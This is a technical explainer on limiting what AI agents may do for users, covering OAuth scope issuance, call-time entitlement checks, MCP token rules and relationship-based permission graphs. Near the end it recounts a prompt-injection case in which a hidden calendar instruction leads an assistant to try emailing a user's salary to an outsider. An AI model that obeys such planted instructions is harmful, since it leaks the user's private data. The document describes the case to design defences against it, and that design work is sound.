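The framework has advanced furthest of the three proposals. It has been discussed in the IETF's group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), which works on identities for running software. The minutes of the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), held on 3 June, record support from several participants. One of them, Yaron Sheffer, nevertheless thought the draft read like a "shopping list of standards" and wanted a clearer account of how WIMSE and OAuth fit together. The IETF's notes from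 the group's next meeting, in July, record more support, but also an objection that the draft conflated definitions.

WIMSE has since adopted the framework as a starting point for its own document, which it can still change before publication. The IETF's status page for Kasselman and colleagues' draft, last updated on 9 September 2026, lists draft-ietf-wimse-aims as its replacement. The "MUST" quoted above comes from the July version, the last one before adoption.

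According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), its OAuth group had no agreed way to choose among drafts on agents and delegation. George Fletcher used Claude to find 32 such drafts from the previous six months, seven of them about the mechanics of delegation. He argued that `sub` and an actor's name aren't enough to represent agents, and called for a more capable delegation mechanism. Pieter Kasselman distinguished practical fixes for existing OAuth systems from replacements for the underlying infrastructure, which could take nearly a decade.

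The OAuth group held more meetings in September and scheduled others for October. Flanagan cautions that discussing a proposal doesn't mean the group has accepted it as a standard. Meanwhile, the operator of an invoice system that accepts agents from several suppliers may have to support both layouts and agree with the operator of each authorization server on which claim identifies the agent.

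## How can the token issuer limit a requested scope to what the user may do?

The authorization server controls which scopes go into a token, so the company can limit the expense agent before it sends any request to the invoice system. In an issuance check, the authorization server compares the scopes the agent requests with what Maya may do, and leaves out any that go further. How well this works depends on what information the authorization server has about Maya, which is often little more than her roles.

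### From requested scope to granted scope

Suppose the invoice system has four scopes: `invoices.read`, `invoices.pay`, `invoices.export` for bulk downloads and `invoices.admin` for changing settings. The agent asks for all four. A full issuance check would go like this:

1. The authorization server identifies the agent, which proves its identity with its own credentials.
2. It identifies Maya, either because she has just signed in or because the agent has sent a token that represents her.
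3. It looks up the scopes that the company lets this agent request. `invoices.admin` isn't among them, so the server removes it.
4. It looks up Maya's roles and the scopes that go with them. Staff in the travel department may read and pay invoices but not export them in bulk, so the server removes `invoices.export`.
5. It asks Maya to approve the two remaining scopes, or checks what she has approved before. She agrees only to `invoices.read`.
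6. It issues a token for `invoices.read` and tells the agent which scope it granted.

Steps 3, 4 and 5 apply the three parts of the intersection rule: the agent's ceiling, Maya's entitlements and Maya's grant. Because the issuer looks up Maya's roles first, it doesn't ask her to approve something she can't pass on. The identity product described in Airlock's *OAuth 2.0 Scopes* filters the requested scopes against the client's list, shows the user what is left, and then filters the scopes she grants. Airlock's customers can use roles as one of the filters.

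Section 3.3 of RFC 6749 (Hardt), the core OAuth specification, allows the authorization server to "fully or partially ignore" the requested scope, based on its own policy or the user's instructions. If the granted scope differs from the requested one, the server must include the granted scope in its response. If the agent doesn't specify a scope, the server must either use a default or refuse the request. A default needs the same check as a requested scope, since it could also exceed what Maya's role allows.

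Section 3.3 permits step 4 but doesn't require it. An authorization server also complies if it grants every scope on the agent's list, whoever the user is.

*Evaluation of Scope Management in Refresh Token Behavior*, a message on the OAuth group's mailing list, likewise interprets the section as leaving the scope to the server's discretion, even when the user has authorised more. It concerns refresh tokens, which let an agent get new access tokens without asking the user again. On this reading, the authorization server can repeat step 4 at every refresh and drop `invoices.pay` if Maya has changed jobs. Any access token it has already issued would keep the old scope until it expired.

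### Which products look up the user's permissions?

Since the standard leaves step 4 optional, it depends on the product and how the company has set it up.

| Product | Does it use the user's permissions to set the scope? | What limits the agent itself? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auth0 | Yes, if the company has turned on role-based access control | The permissions an administrator grants to the client |
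| Keycloak | Yes, for scopes that an administrator has tied to a role | The roles and scopes assigned to the client |
| Ping Identity | Not in the standard setup for agents | The scopes and users an administrator selects |
| FusionAuth | A stated aim, but the limits set at registration don't use them | The scopes set for the agent's web domain |

Auth0, which runs authorization servers for other companies, has the most direct version of step 4. A customer can turn on role-based access control (RBAC) for an API, the interface through which software calls a service such as the invoice system. According to Auth0's *Enable RBAC*, the token's scope then includes only those requested permissions that are also assigned to the user. With RBAC off, an application can request any permission defined for the API, and the token will include it.

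The same lookup applies when an MCP server exchanges Maya's token for one that works with another of the company's APIs. In Auth0's *On-Behalf-Of Token Exchange*, the new token's scopes follow her RBAC policies, and an administrator chooses which permissions the MCP server may use on behalf of users. Auth0 tells developers that an agent's token for their own APIs is "scoped to the user's permissions", which, given how the RBAC setting works, is true only if they have turned that setting on.

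Two other settings can undo the result. Customers can write scripts, which Auth0 calls Actions, that set scopes and override those from RBAC. They can also add a `permissions` claim to the token, which Auth0 fills with all the permissions assigned to the user. If the agent requests only `invoices.read`, the token's `scope` will be `invoices.read`, but its `permissions` claim will also include `invoices.pay`. An invoice system that checked only `permissions` would let the agent pay bills, so it should require the permission to appear in both `scope` and `permissions`.

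Keycloak, an open-source authorization server, can put Maya's roles in the token. *Assigning permissions using roles and groups*, a manual for Red Hat's version of Keycloak, explains that every client receives all of the user's roles by default. To give the expense agent fewer, an administrator has to turn off the "Full Scope Allowed" setting and select the roles the agent may receive. The token will then contain only the selected roles that Maya has.

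In Keycloak, an administrator must separately attach a role to a scope so that only users with that role can get it. TU Graz's *Scopes in Keycloak* explains how to do this and warns that a scope with no role attached is available to everyone. An administrator who creates `invoices.pay` without attaching a role has therefore skipped step 4 for that scope.

Keycloak has officially supported token exchange since version 26.2, and Keycloak (2025) notes that customers can block exchanges that request particular scopes. By default, according to Keycloak's *Configuring and using token exchange*, a client can request scopes that weren't in the original token, but an administrator can apply a policy that only allows exchanges to narrow the scopes. Adding scopes doesn't necessarily exceed Maya's entitlements. If her invoice app had asked only for `invoices.read`, a new token with `invoices.pay` would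 still be within her role, though it might go beyond what she had agreed to. An exchange that only narrows scopes can still produce a token that exceeds her role if the original token already did.

Ping Identity's setup for agents starts from the agent's permissions. In *Configure an "on behalf of" authentication flow for AI agents*, an administrator selects the users or groups that the agent may act for and the scopes that it may request. These settings can keep the agent from acting for Tom at all, but none of the steps looks up what Maya may do in the application. In the sample output, the agent exchanges a user token with the scope `openid` for a token with `read-data`. The scopes might be placeholders, but Ping's server does allow this. Ping Identity's *Token exchange* explains that the server works out the new token's scopes afresh instead of copying them, and that they can be broader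 than the old ones. A customer that wants step 4 would have to add the lookup itself or leave it to the application.

FusionAuth announced version 1.70, which adds token exchange, on 29 October 2026. It argues that an agent needs "a strictly bounded slice of that user's permissions". However, when an AI application first connects, its limits depend on its web domain. The customer approves certain domains and sets the scopes for each one, and the application can't widen them. The agent's maximum scopes are therefore the same whether it acts for Maya or for the finance director. A separate policy then controls which narrower delegation tokens MCP servers can get. These tokens stay within Maya's permissions only if the policy looks up those permissions or the original token was already within them.

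In several of these products, an empty setting means no limit. If an administrator leaves the permissions field blank for an agent in Ping, the agent can request every scope the application has. An Airlock client with no registered scopes may request any scope. Keycloak had a related flaw in a policy meant to keep "Full Scope Allowed" off. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-18570* (2026), the policy checked the setting only if a request to create a client included it, so leaving it out produced a client with full access.

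A company can test for a missing step 4 without knowing how its product works. The company signs in as an employee who isn't allowed to make payments and has the agent request `invoices.pay`. If the returned token includes that scope, the authorization server is checking only the agent.

### What a role lookup can't find

Even a correct role lookup gives Maya's agent and Tom's agent the same scope, `invoices.read`, though Maya and Tom may read mostly different invoices. The role separates employees who may read some invoices from those who may read none, but it doesn't list the 400 invoices Maya may read.

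More specific roles help a little. The company could create `invoices.travel.read` for the travel department and a separate scope for the legal department, so that Maya's agent could not read invoice 7,312. But if a manager shares one legal invoice with Maya for a day, the company would have to create a scope for that invoice or give her access to all the legal department's invoices.

The authorization server also can't check a payment against Maya's approval limit when it issues the token, even if it has her $5,000 limit on record, because the agent hasn't chosen a bill to pay yet.

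FusionAuth cites an ABC News report of August 2026 about a man in Australia who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his AI assistant to move him to the top. The assistant was able to cancel the first person's place because the booking system didn't check who owned a reservation. FusionAuth uses the case to argue for narrower tokens. But the man could presumably cancel his own bookings, so a role lookup would have allowed a scope such as `bookings.cancel`, which the assistant could still have used to cancel someone else's booking.

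### Asking for one invoice and one amount

Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension standardised in RFC 9396, let the agent describe the access it wants in more detail. LoginRadius' *Delegated Flows*, from a company that sells identity software, contrasts reading the invoices of one vendor with reading all finance data. To pay a $450 courier bill, Maya's agent could send this:

```json
"authorization_details": [
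  {
    "type": "invoice_payment",
    "actions": ["pay"],
    "identifier": "212",
    "max_amount": "450.00",
    "currency": "USD"
  }
]
```

Every entry must have a `type`, which determines what else it can contain. RFC 9396 defines a few common fields, including `actions` and `identifier`. The company would define `invoice_payment` itself, along with fields such as `max_amount`. An authorization server must reject a request containing a type it doesn't know. If the server approves the request, it can put the details in the token for the invoice system to enforce.

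To check the request properly, the authorization server has to understand its format and also know whether Maya may pay invoice 212 and whether $450 is within both her limit and the agent's limit of $500. It may well store the agent's limit itself, but the invoice system records which department invoice 212 belongs to, and probably Maya's payment limit as well.

The company could copy these records to the authorization server and keep the copy up to date, or have the authorization server query the invoice system before it issues each token. A query returns the current permissions and avoids a second copy. The agent can't get a token while the invoice system is down, but it couldn't pay the bill then anyway.

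The authorization server could also pass the details on without checking them against Maya's entitlements. They would still limit the agent's grant to one invoice and one amount, and the result will be correct if the invoice system checks her entitlements itself. But the system's developers may see an invoice number in a signed token and assume that someone has already checked it. The agent could then ask for invoice 7,312 by number and get it. With `invoices.read`, the developers can at least tell that nobody has checked a particular invoice.

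The token issuer and the resource server can also each set some of the limits. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Secure agent permissions with Vault*, the resource server is Vault, a product that stores passwords and other secrets. A developer signs in through Auth0 and creates a delegated token with structured details, while an operator registers the agent in Vault with "ceiling policies". Vault therefore has its own record of the most that the agent may do for a user.

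Structured requests suit payments better than searches, because the agent can't list the invoices it needs before it has looked for them. It could search with `invoices.read` and then make a structured request to pay each invoice. A token for payments of up to $450 might still let the agent pay $450 twice. To prevent this, the company would have to define the limit as a total and have the invoice system track what the agent has spent.

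### When the agent asks for too much

If a request exceeds the limits, the authorization server can refuse it, grant part of it or ask the user for approval.

Hardt defines the error `access_denied` for a refusal by the user or the authorization server, and `invalid_scope` for a scope that is invalid, unknown or malformed. It isn't always clear whether a server should return an error or leave out the scope. In *BDA-03* (Wang and Thompson, 2021), testers of health-data servers discuss whether a server should fail their test for ignoring invalid scopes. Wang asks whether this violates section 5.2 of the specification, where `invalid_scope` also covers a scope that "exceeds the scope granted by the resource owner". Thompson points to section 3.3, which lets the server ignore part of a request. An agent therefore has to be ready for either an error or a missing scope.

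Keycloak can either reject a request or limit the token to what the user's roles allow, depending on whether the client names the services it wants to use. In one of Keycloak's examples, a client asks for a token for two services, but the user has a role at only one of them, so Keycloak rejects the whole request. If the client hadn't named the services, Keycloak would have worked them out from the scopes and the user's roles, and issued a token for those.

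Granting part of the requested scope is usually better when that part is useful by itself. If Tom may read invoices but not pay them, his agent can still match his receipts and list what is due. The agent should compare the scope in the response with the one it requested, and tell Tom at the start that it won't be able to pay. Refusing the whole request is safer when completing only part of the task would leave the user worse off, for example if the agent could cancel an old booking but not make the new one.

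The authorization server can also ask the user to approve a request. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the server either decline a request that needs explicit confirmation or get further authorization from the user. The server can get this authorization through Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which can send a notification to Maya's phone, where she approves or rejects the request.

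Kasselman and colleagues forbid agents from treating a click on an "Are you sure?" button in the agent's own chat window as sufficient authorization. They require the click to be tied to a grant from the authorization server, which would otherwise have only the agent's claim that Maya had clicked. They also note that CIBA fits poorly when an agent needs confirmation in the middle of a task, and that this may need further design work.

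Token exchange makes approval harder because the user may not be present. Ping Identity can't ask for consent during an exchange, so the application has to get it beforehand. If a client requires consent, Keycloak allows the exchange only when the user has already agreed to every requested scope. Auth0 tells customers to skip user consent here because the service making the exchange belongs to the same company as the API. That is reasonable for the company's own invoices, but it leaves the role lookup as the only part of the issuance check that depends on who the user is.

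### Why Maya's consent isn't enough

Packt's *Using OAuth2 scopes*, from a book on Keycloak, describes authorization with scopes as "solely based on user consent" and recommends it for letting outside applications use a company's APIs. Relying on consent alone works for data that users own, such as their photos, but not for the company's invoices.

Suppose the authorization server skips step 4 and asks her to approve `invoices.export`, and she clicks "Allow". Her click shows that she wants the agent to have this access, but not that the company lets her have it. If her click were enough, any employee could gain new permissions by installing an agent and approving everything it asked for.

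Approval prompts let a user stop an agent's mistakes, but they don't limit the agent to what the user may access. Ping Identity suggests that letting an agent request all of an application's scopes might suit workflows in which users must approve risky operations. Maya could then stop the agent from paying the wrong supplier. But if she wants to read invoice 7,312, which she isn't allowed to see, she will approve the agent's request for it.

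Who can approve a request therefore depends on which limit it exceeds:

| The request exceeds | Who can raise the limit | What the authorization server should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What Maya has granted | Maya | Ask her |
| The agent's ceiling | The administrator responsible for the agent | Refuse or grant less |
| Maya's entitlements | Whoever controls access to the invoices | Refuse or grant less |

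The authorization server can follow this table only if it can determine which limit applies. For `invoices.export`, it needs only Maya's role. But a request for `invoices.read` looks the same whether the agent is going to read invoice 212 or invoice 7,312, so only the invoice system can refuse access to invoice 7,312.

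## How can the resource server check the user's entitlements at each call?

When the agent requests an invoice, the invoice system can identify the invoice and the department it belongs to, which the authorization server could not do when it issued the token. The invoice system can then check the request against Maya's current entitlements before returning any data.

### One request for invoice 7,312

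Suppose the expense agent presents a delegation token that names Maya and the agent, with the scope `invoices.read`, and asks for invoice 7,312. A full check goes like this:

1. The invoice system validates the token's signature, issuer, audience and expiry time, and checks that the sender owns the token. Everything is in order.
2. It uses the issuer and the identifier `maya-4471` to find Maya's local account.
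3. It loads its own record of invoice 7,312, which belongs to the legal department. It ignores anything the agent says about the invoice, because that could be wrong.
4. It tests Maya's permission on this invoice. She may read the travel department's invoices, and nobody has shared this one with her, so the test fails.
5. It tests the agent's ceiling, which covers reading every invoice. This test passes.
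6. It tests the granted scope. `invoices.read` covers reading, so this test passes too.
7. It allows the request only if steps 4, 5 and 6 all pass, so it refuses.

The same procedure gives different results for other requests:

| Request | Maya's entitlements | Agent's ceiling | Granted scope | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read invoice 212 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Allow |
| Read invoice 7,312 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Refuse |
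| Pay a $450 bill from her department | Pass | Pass | Fail | Refuse, and name the missing scope |
| List all unpaid invoices | Pass for some | Pass | Pass | Return only the ones she may read |

For a payment, the system should take the amount from the transfer it is about to make. If it trusted a separate figure from the agent, the agent could describe a $4,800 payment as $450 and get past both limits.

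When the agent requests a list, the system should filter the invoices by Maya's entitlements before it counts, adds or sorts them. If her agent asks for the company's total spending on law firms, a total over all 10,000 invoices would reveal something about the legal department even if the agent never opened one of its invoices. The system should also filter the invoices before sending them to the agent. If it sends everything and tells the model to show Maya only her own invoices, the data has already left the system.

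How the server refuses a call affects what the agent does next. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server returns the web status code 401 for an invalid or expired token and 403 for insufficient permissions. If the token lacks a scope, the server should add the error `insufficient_scope` and list the scopes the request needs. An agent working for a user should then request a new token with those scopes, a process called step-up authorization. The server should include this error for the failed payment, since Maya can grant `invoices.pay`. It should omit the error for invoice 7,312, because the agent would send Maya to a consent screen that can't help her. The server can also return 404, the code for "not found", both for invoices she can't read and for numbers that don't exist, so that her agent can't find out which invoice numbers are in use by trying them all.

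### In the application or the database

The simplest place for the check is the invoice application, which already has the access lists. Its developers add a test to every function that reads or changes an invoice, and they have to remember less obvious ones such as the PDF download and the bulk export. Some older applications hide a button from employees who aren't allowed to use it but never test the request behind the button. That restricts people who work through the screen, but the application will still carry out the request if an agent sends it directly through the API.

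A database can apply the rule to every query instead. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator can turn on row-level security for the invoice table and add a policy such as this:

```sql
CREATE POLICY department_readers ON invoices
FOR SELECT USING (department IN (
  SELECT department FROM invoice_readers
  WHERE user_id = current_setting('app.user_id')
));
```

Before each query, the application sets `app.user_id` to Maya's identifier. A query for all invoices then returns only her 400, a query for invoice 7,312 returns nothing, and totals include only the rows she may read. A developer who forgets the test in a new export function no longer exposes the whole table.

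The database still relies on the application to identify the user. If the application reuses a connection and forgets to change `app.user_id`, Maya gets the previous user's invoices. PostgreSQL also exempts administrators and, by default, the table's owner from these policies, so an application that logs in as the owner gets all 10,000 rows. An agent that writes its own database queries could set `app.user_id` to the finance director's identifier, because any database session can change a custom setting like this one. The company should either let the agent run only fixed queries or give each user a separate database login that the agent can't switch.

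### In a separate policy service

A company with dozens of applications may not want to write the same rules in each one. It can move the decision to a policy service, which the applications query before they act. Security engineers call the service a policy decision point and the application a policy enforcement point, because the application still has to stop the request when the service denies it.

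Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, define a common format for these calls. It is the work of AuthZEN, a working group of the OpenID Foundation, and became final in January 2026. The application sends a subject, an action, a resource and, optionally, some context:

```json
{
  "subject": { "type": "user", "id": "maya-4471" },
  "action": { "name": "can_read" },
  "resource": {
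    "type": "invoice",
    "id": "7312",
    "properties": { "department": "legal" }
  },
  "context": { "agent": "expense-agent" }
}
```

The service replies with `"decision": false`, and the application must then refuse the request. The standard leaves the policy language and the storage of permissions to each product. Many policy services store no data about resources, so the invoice system includes the department here. If it sends the wrong department, the decision may be wrong too.

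The standard has a field for one subject, but the intersection rule involves both Maya and her agent. Putting the agent in the context, as above, works only if a policy uses it. Otherwise, the agent would get all of Maya's access. The invoice system could instead send two queries in one request, one about Maya and one about the agent. With the option `deny_on_first_deny`, the service stops at the first refusal, so the agent gets access only if both queries are approved. With `permit_on_first_permit`, the service stops at the first approval. An application that used this option by mistake and accepted that one approval would let the agent do anything that either Maya or the agent is allowed to do.

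For MCP tools, somebody also has to translate the tool call into this format. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) proposes putting the translation in each tool's definition. For a tool called `get_invoice`, the translation could take the user from the token's `sub` claim, the invoice number from the tool's arguments and the agent from the token's `client_id`. The draft requires at least part of the subject to come from the token. Otherwise the model, which writes the arguments, could name the finance director as the user. The translation can use any claim in the token, so a company that runs several agents under one client registration could take the agent's name from `act` instead of `client_id`.

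A tool can also require more than one permission. In one of the draft's examples, a tool copies a file, and the translation produces two questions: whether the user may read the source and whether she may write to the destination.

If the translation doesn't name an action, the draft uses the tool's name as the action. A message in the *Updated COAZ proposal* thread on the OpenID AuthZEN mailing list distinguishes between checking whether the user may call a file tool with a particular file as its input and checking whether the user may read that file. A policy for the first check could easily test only the tool's name. Since Maya may call `get_invoice`, such a policy would also let her read invoice 7,312.

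In June, the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced that the proposal had become an official working group draft. In July, *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) announced that the group had published two drafts: a general framework for any protocol, and a version for MCP with a default translation for every type of MCP message. Both drafts still have to go through the Foundation's approval process.

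### At a gateway in front of an older service

If a service is too old to change, the company can put a gateway in front of it that checks every request. In *Mastering Secure APIs and AI Agents with Zero Trust and Fine-Grained Authorization*, embesozzi configures a gateway that reads the user's name, roles and tenant from the token. The gateway then sends the policy service an AuthZEN request in which the web address is the resource and the web method, such as GET, is the action. If the policy service denies access, the gateway blocks the call.

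This works well for a request to read `/invoices/7312`, because the address contains the invoice number. The policy service also needs a record of who may read that invoice, since neither the address nor the token contains the invoice's department. Searches are harder because a request to `/invoices/search` doesn't identify any invoice. The gateway has to either add a filter that the old service understands or remove invoices from the reply. Removing them won't correct a total that the service has already calculated.

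A gateway also checks only the requests that pass through it. The old service should accept connections only from the gateway, or an agent that can reach the service another way can skip the check.

### Permissions as a graph of relationships

Whichever component makes the decision needs a record of who may read what. Google built Zanzibar to store and check these records for Drive, Calendar, YouTube and hundreds of other services. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019) report in *Zanzibar* that the system stored trillions of access rules and answered millions of requests per second, 95% of them in under 10 milliseconds. It was available more than 99.999% of the time over three years.

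Zanzibar stores permissions as short statements called tuples. Each has an object, a relation and a user or group, as in "video X, viewer, user A", an example from Pang and colleagues' slides. The company could describe its invoices this way:

```
department:travel   reader       user:maya
department:legal    reader       user:priya
invoice:212         department   department:travel
invoice:7312        department   department:legal
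```

A schema then explains how one relation follows from others. This one is in the language of OpenFGA, an open-source system based on Zanzibar:

```
type invoice
  relations
    define department: [department]
    define viewer: [user]
    define can_read: viewer or reader from department
```

The last line lets someone read an invoice if she is a viewer of that invoice or a reader of its department. To check whether Maya can read invoice 212, OpenFGA goes from the invoice to the travel department, finds Maya among its readers and returns true. Invoice 7,312 belongs to the legal department, whose only reader is Priya, so the same check returns false.

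If a manager shares invoice 7,312 with Maya, the company adds one tuple, `invoice:7312 viewer user:maya`. According to OpenFGA's *What is Google Zanzibar?*, OpenFGA tuples can have conditions, a feature not in the Zanzibar paper, so Maya's access could expire after a day. OpenFGA can also list all the objects a user may access, which the invoice system can use to filter a search. Unlike Zanzibar, OpenFGA runs on an ordinary database such as PostgreSQL or MySQL.

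Agents can have tuples too. In OpenFGA's *Modeling Agents as Principals*, a bot that sorts reported problems becomes a member of a project, so it can read the project's issues but can't delete them. The company could set the expense agent's ceiling the same way, by making the agent a reader of every department. But a check on the agent alone would then return true for invoice 7,312, no matter who asked for it. When an application needs to check both the user and the agent, OpenFGA suggests sending the two checks in a batch. For invoice 7,312, the check on Maya returns false, so the invoice system refuses the request.

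OpenFGA's other guides describe ways to narrow the agent's access. *AI Agent Authorization* recommends recording the delegation as a relation, such as `can_act_on_behalf_of`, so that the company can cancel it without changing the user's own permissions. *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents* describes a stricter approach, in which agents have no permanent permissions and get access to specific actions only when a task needs them.

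### Adding agents to an existing graph

Ibrahim and Li propose an overlay that adds agents to a company's existing graph of employee permissions and leaves the rules for people as they are. They built it for OpenFGA. With the overlay, the company doesn't have to rewrite every rule to mention agents, which would be slow and easy to get wrong.

The overlay adds three types of object: agents, sessions and what they call scopes. Their scopes are areas of the organisation, such as a project or a department, and aren't the labels in a token, so "work area" is a clearer name for them here. A session is one running instance of an agent. For Maya, the new tuples could look like this:

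```
user:maya           delegatee   agent:expense-agent
session:s1          actor       agent:expense-agent
workarea:travel     holder      session:s1
department:travel   in_scope    workarea:travel
```

The tuples record that Maya has delegated to the expense agent, that the agent is running in session `s1`, that this session is active in the travel work area, and that the travel department's invoices belong to that area. The first tuple can have a condition, such as an expiry time or a requirement that the agent be on the company's network. An agent can also delegate to another agent, which forms a chain.

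For each permission, such as reading, the overlay then combines the old rule with a new one:

> who can read now = who could read before ∪ (agents active in the work area ∩ agents with a delegation from someone who could read before)

The symbol ∪ means union, so meeting either side grants access. People get access through the left side, as before, while agents can get it only by meeting both conditions on the right. If Maya's delegation expires or her agent's session leaves the travel area, the agent loses the access it had through her.

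Ibrahim and Li prove two properties of this construction. The first is that the overlay doesn't change access for anyone already in the system. An existing user can read an invoice after the change if and only if she could read it before. The proof relies on agents being a type of object that didn't exist in the old graph. The right side of the formula contains only agents, so it can't add or remove a person.

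The second proof shows that an agent has a permission on an object only if a human has that permission under the original rules, an unbroken chain of valid delegations connects that human to the agent, and the agent has an active session in a suitable work area. An agent can't appear on the left side of the formula, because the old rules contain no agents, so it must be on the right side. The proof then follows the delegations back, one link at a time, to a human with access. Both results assume that the company sets up the overlay correctly. For example, it must derive the agents' access from a group of people no larger than the group that already had the permission.

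The second result is weaker than the intersection rule because the human it refers to doesn't have to be the one who made the request. Suppose Priya, in the legal department, also uses the expense agent and has a session open in the legal work area. Maya now asks the agent for invoice 7,312. The queries in Ibrahim and Li's design name the agent, the permission and the resource, but not the user. The agent has an active session in the legal area and a delegation from Priya, who may read the invoice, so the answer is yes. Maya gets the invoice even though every condition in the proof holds.

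The company can fix this by giving each user's agent its own identity, such as `agent:expense-agent-maya`. If nobody else delegates to that agent, directly or through a chain, the human in the proof can only be Maya. Otherwise, the invoice system must also check Maya's own permission, as in OpenFGA's batch check.

The invoice system still has to check the scope in the token. In the basic version of the overlay, Maya's delegation covers every permission that the company extends to agents, so a delegation meant for reading would also allow payments if the company had extended both. Ibrahim and Li allow for narrower delegations but leave each company to define what counts as narrower.

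To find out how much the overlay slows down checks, Ibrahim and Li generated artificial data for two kinds of service. One resembled Google Drive, with nested folders and documents, and the other resembled Slack, with workspaces and channels. They made eight versions of the Drive data and five of the Slack data, in increasing sizes. Each version came with and without the overlay, and the permissions for people were identical in both. They ran 1,000 operations on each, on a computer with a 13th-generation Intel i7 processor and 16 GB of memory. The smallest and largest versions gave these results:

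| Data | Tuples without and with the overlay | Median check without and with the overlay | Increase in the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive, 20 users and 8 agents | 120 and 150 | 2.0 ms and 2.2 ms | 1.10 times |
| Drive, 1,000 users and 500 agents | 766,600 and 786,300 | 5.3 ms and 6.8 ms | 2.20 times |
| Slack, 50 users and 5 agents | 90 and 120 | 2.0 ms and 2.0 ms | 1.01 times |
| Slack, 1,200 users and 300 agents | 373,300 and 386,700 | 3.7 ms and 4.5 ms | 2.16 times |

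A typical check therefore stayed under 7 milliseconds, far less than the time a language model takes to choose an action. But the mean more than doubled in the largest versions while the median rose by 32% at most, so a minority of checks became much slower. Ibrahim and Li report only means and medians, which don't show how slow the worst checks were. Memory use rose by 20% at most.

The overlay may also slow checks less than these figures suggest, because some of the slowdown may come from writes rather than from the larger graph. All 1,000 operations were checks in the test without the overlay, but with it, one in five was a write that added a delegation, a new session and a work area for that session. Ibrahim and Li included these writes because agents start and stop all the time. The writes took a median of between 4.5 and 9.4 milliseconds. The tests measured speed, and Ibrahim and Li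 checked only a small set of decisions by hand for correctness.

### The tool server between the agent and the data

So far, the agent has called the invoice system directly. If it goes through an MCP server instead, the server sends its own request to the invoice system, and that request may not identify Maya.

The current MCP specification, from July 2026, requires the agent to name the MCP server it wants to use when it requests a token, even if the authorization server doesn't support this. The agent must send the token with every request, and the MCP server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes this version as a security-hardening release that turned lessons from audience confusion and confused deputies into firm requirements.

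For the second request, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the MCP server from passing on the token it received. To call another service that uses OAuth, the server needs a separate token from that service's authorization server. Without this rule, the invoice system would have to accept tokens meant for the MCP server and would lose the audience check's protection.

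However, passing on the token was also the easiest way to identify Maya to the invoice system, and the specification doesn't require the replacement token to name her. Its section on the confused deputy covers a narrower attack, in which someone uses a stolen authorization code to get a token without the user's consent. An MCP server can therefore follow all these rules and still use one account for every user.

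*MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, November 2025) argues that this was predictable because MCP forbade servers to pass tokens on but offered no standard alternative. The post shows that the setup instructions for three official MCP servers require a service account token for Grafana, a personal access token for GitHub and a secret key for Stripe. A personal access token may be harmless if Maya uses her own and runs the server on her laptop. If her team shares the server, everyone on the team gets the access of whoever created the token.

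With a service account, the invoice system allows the request for invoice 7,312, so the only remaining protection is whatever check the MCP server does itself. That can be enough if the MCP server checks Maya's access with a policy service before every query, but forgetting the check in one tool exposes 10,000 invoices.

Surapani and colleagues describe a similar gap in Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud platform for running agents. Amazon's access management system checks the action and resource in every call against the agent's service role, but it has no record of the human behind the call. It can therefore allow a call even when that person isn't entitled to the resource.

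With token exchange, the invoice system gets a new token that still names Maya. The system looks up her entitlements and refuses invoice 7,312, even if the MCP server failed to check. Glama's *ADR-005*, the design record of an open-source MCP server for the file-sharing platform Nextcloud, sets out a decision to stop passing tokens through entirely. The new design verifies the audience of each incoming token and exchanges the token when necessary.

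Exchange works only if the invoice system accepts tokens for individual users and has an account for each of them. If an older system has only a single login, the company has to put the check in the MCP server or a gateway instead, and should limit the shared account to the data that the server's tools need.

### How the position of the check changes the outcome

Surapani and colleagues reason through an example, without testing it experimentally, in which the position of the check matters a great deal. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a hidden request to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The assistant reads the invitation, then tries to look up the salary and email it. Their design refuses both actions because the user only delegated permission to read her calendar and because the instruction came from an untrusted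 source. They then consider what would happen to the email if the check were somewhere else.

| Position of the check | What it can do about the email |
| --- | --- |
| Next to the model | Block it, but without knowing that the instruction came from an invitation, unless other software supplies this. A sub-agent that calls the email tool by another route avoids the check. |
| Around the email tool | Block all outside recipients. It can't distinguish this email from one the user asked for. |
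| At a gateway to the email service | Refuse every outside email or allow this one, unless the token records the chain of delegation. |
| In the software that coordinates the agent | Refuse it for the right reason, if this software tracks where each piece of text came from. |
| In the email service itself | Stop a call that went around all the other checks. |

Surapani and colleagues conclude that no single point in the system has both the full history of the task and control over the final action, so they recommend several layers of checks. Checks near the model have more information about the task but are easier to bypass, while those near the data are hard to bypass but often have only the credential holder's name.

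Invoice 7,312 needs a different kind of check from the salary. Employees can usually look up their own salaries, so the payroll system would allow the assistant's request if it checked only the user's entitlements. The request is wrong only because it falls outside the task, and the payroll system may have no record of the task. The decision on invoice 7,312 depends on Maya's permissions and the invoice's department, regardless of why the agent wants the invoice or who suggested it. The invoice system has both pieces of information as long as the request reaches it in Maya's name.

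## What is gained and lost by checking at issuance or at call time?

A company can have the authorization server check Maya's roles before it issues a token, have the invoice system check her entitlements at every call, or do both. The two checks catch different things, and they differ in how current they are, how much overhead they add and what happens when part of the system fails.

| | Issuance check | Call-time check |
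| --- | --- | --- |
| Freshness | As current as the last token | As current as the records the server reads |
| Precision | Usually roles and kinds of action | The particular invoice and amount |
| Delay | One lookup per token | At least one lookup per call |
| Availability | Existing tokens keep working if the authorization server fails | The server has to refuse calls if it can't read the permissions |
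| Privacy | The token may reveal the user's roles to every server that gets it | A central policy service can record everything the user opens |
| Systems to change | The authorization server | Every resource server, or a gateway in front of it |

Precision often determines which check to use, because a role lookup can't distinguish Maya's invoices from Tom's. The other five rows matter most when either check could enforce the rule, as with a payment role that an employee either has or lacks.

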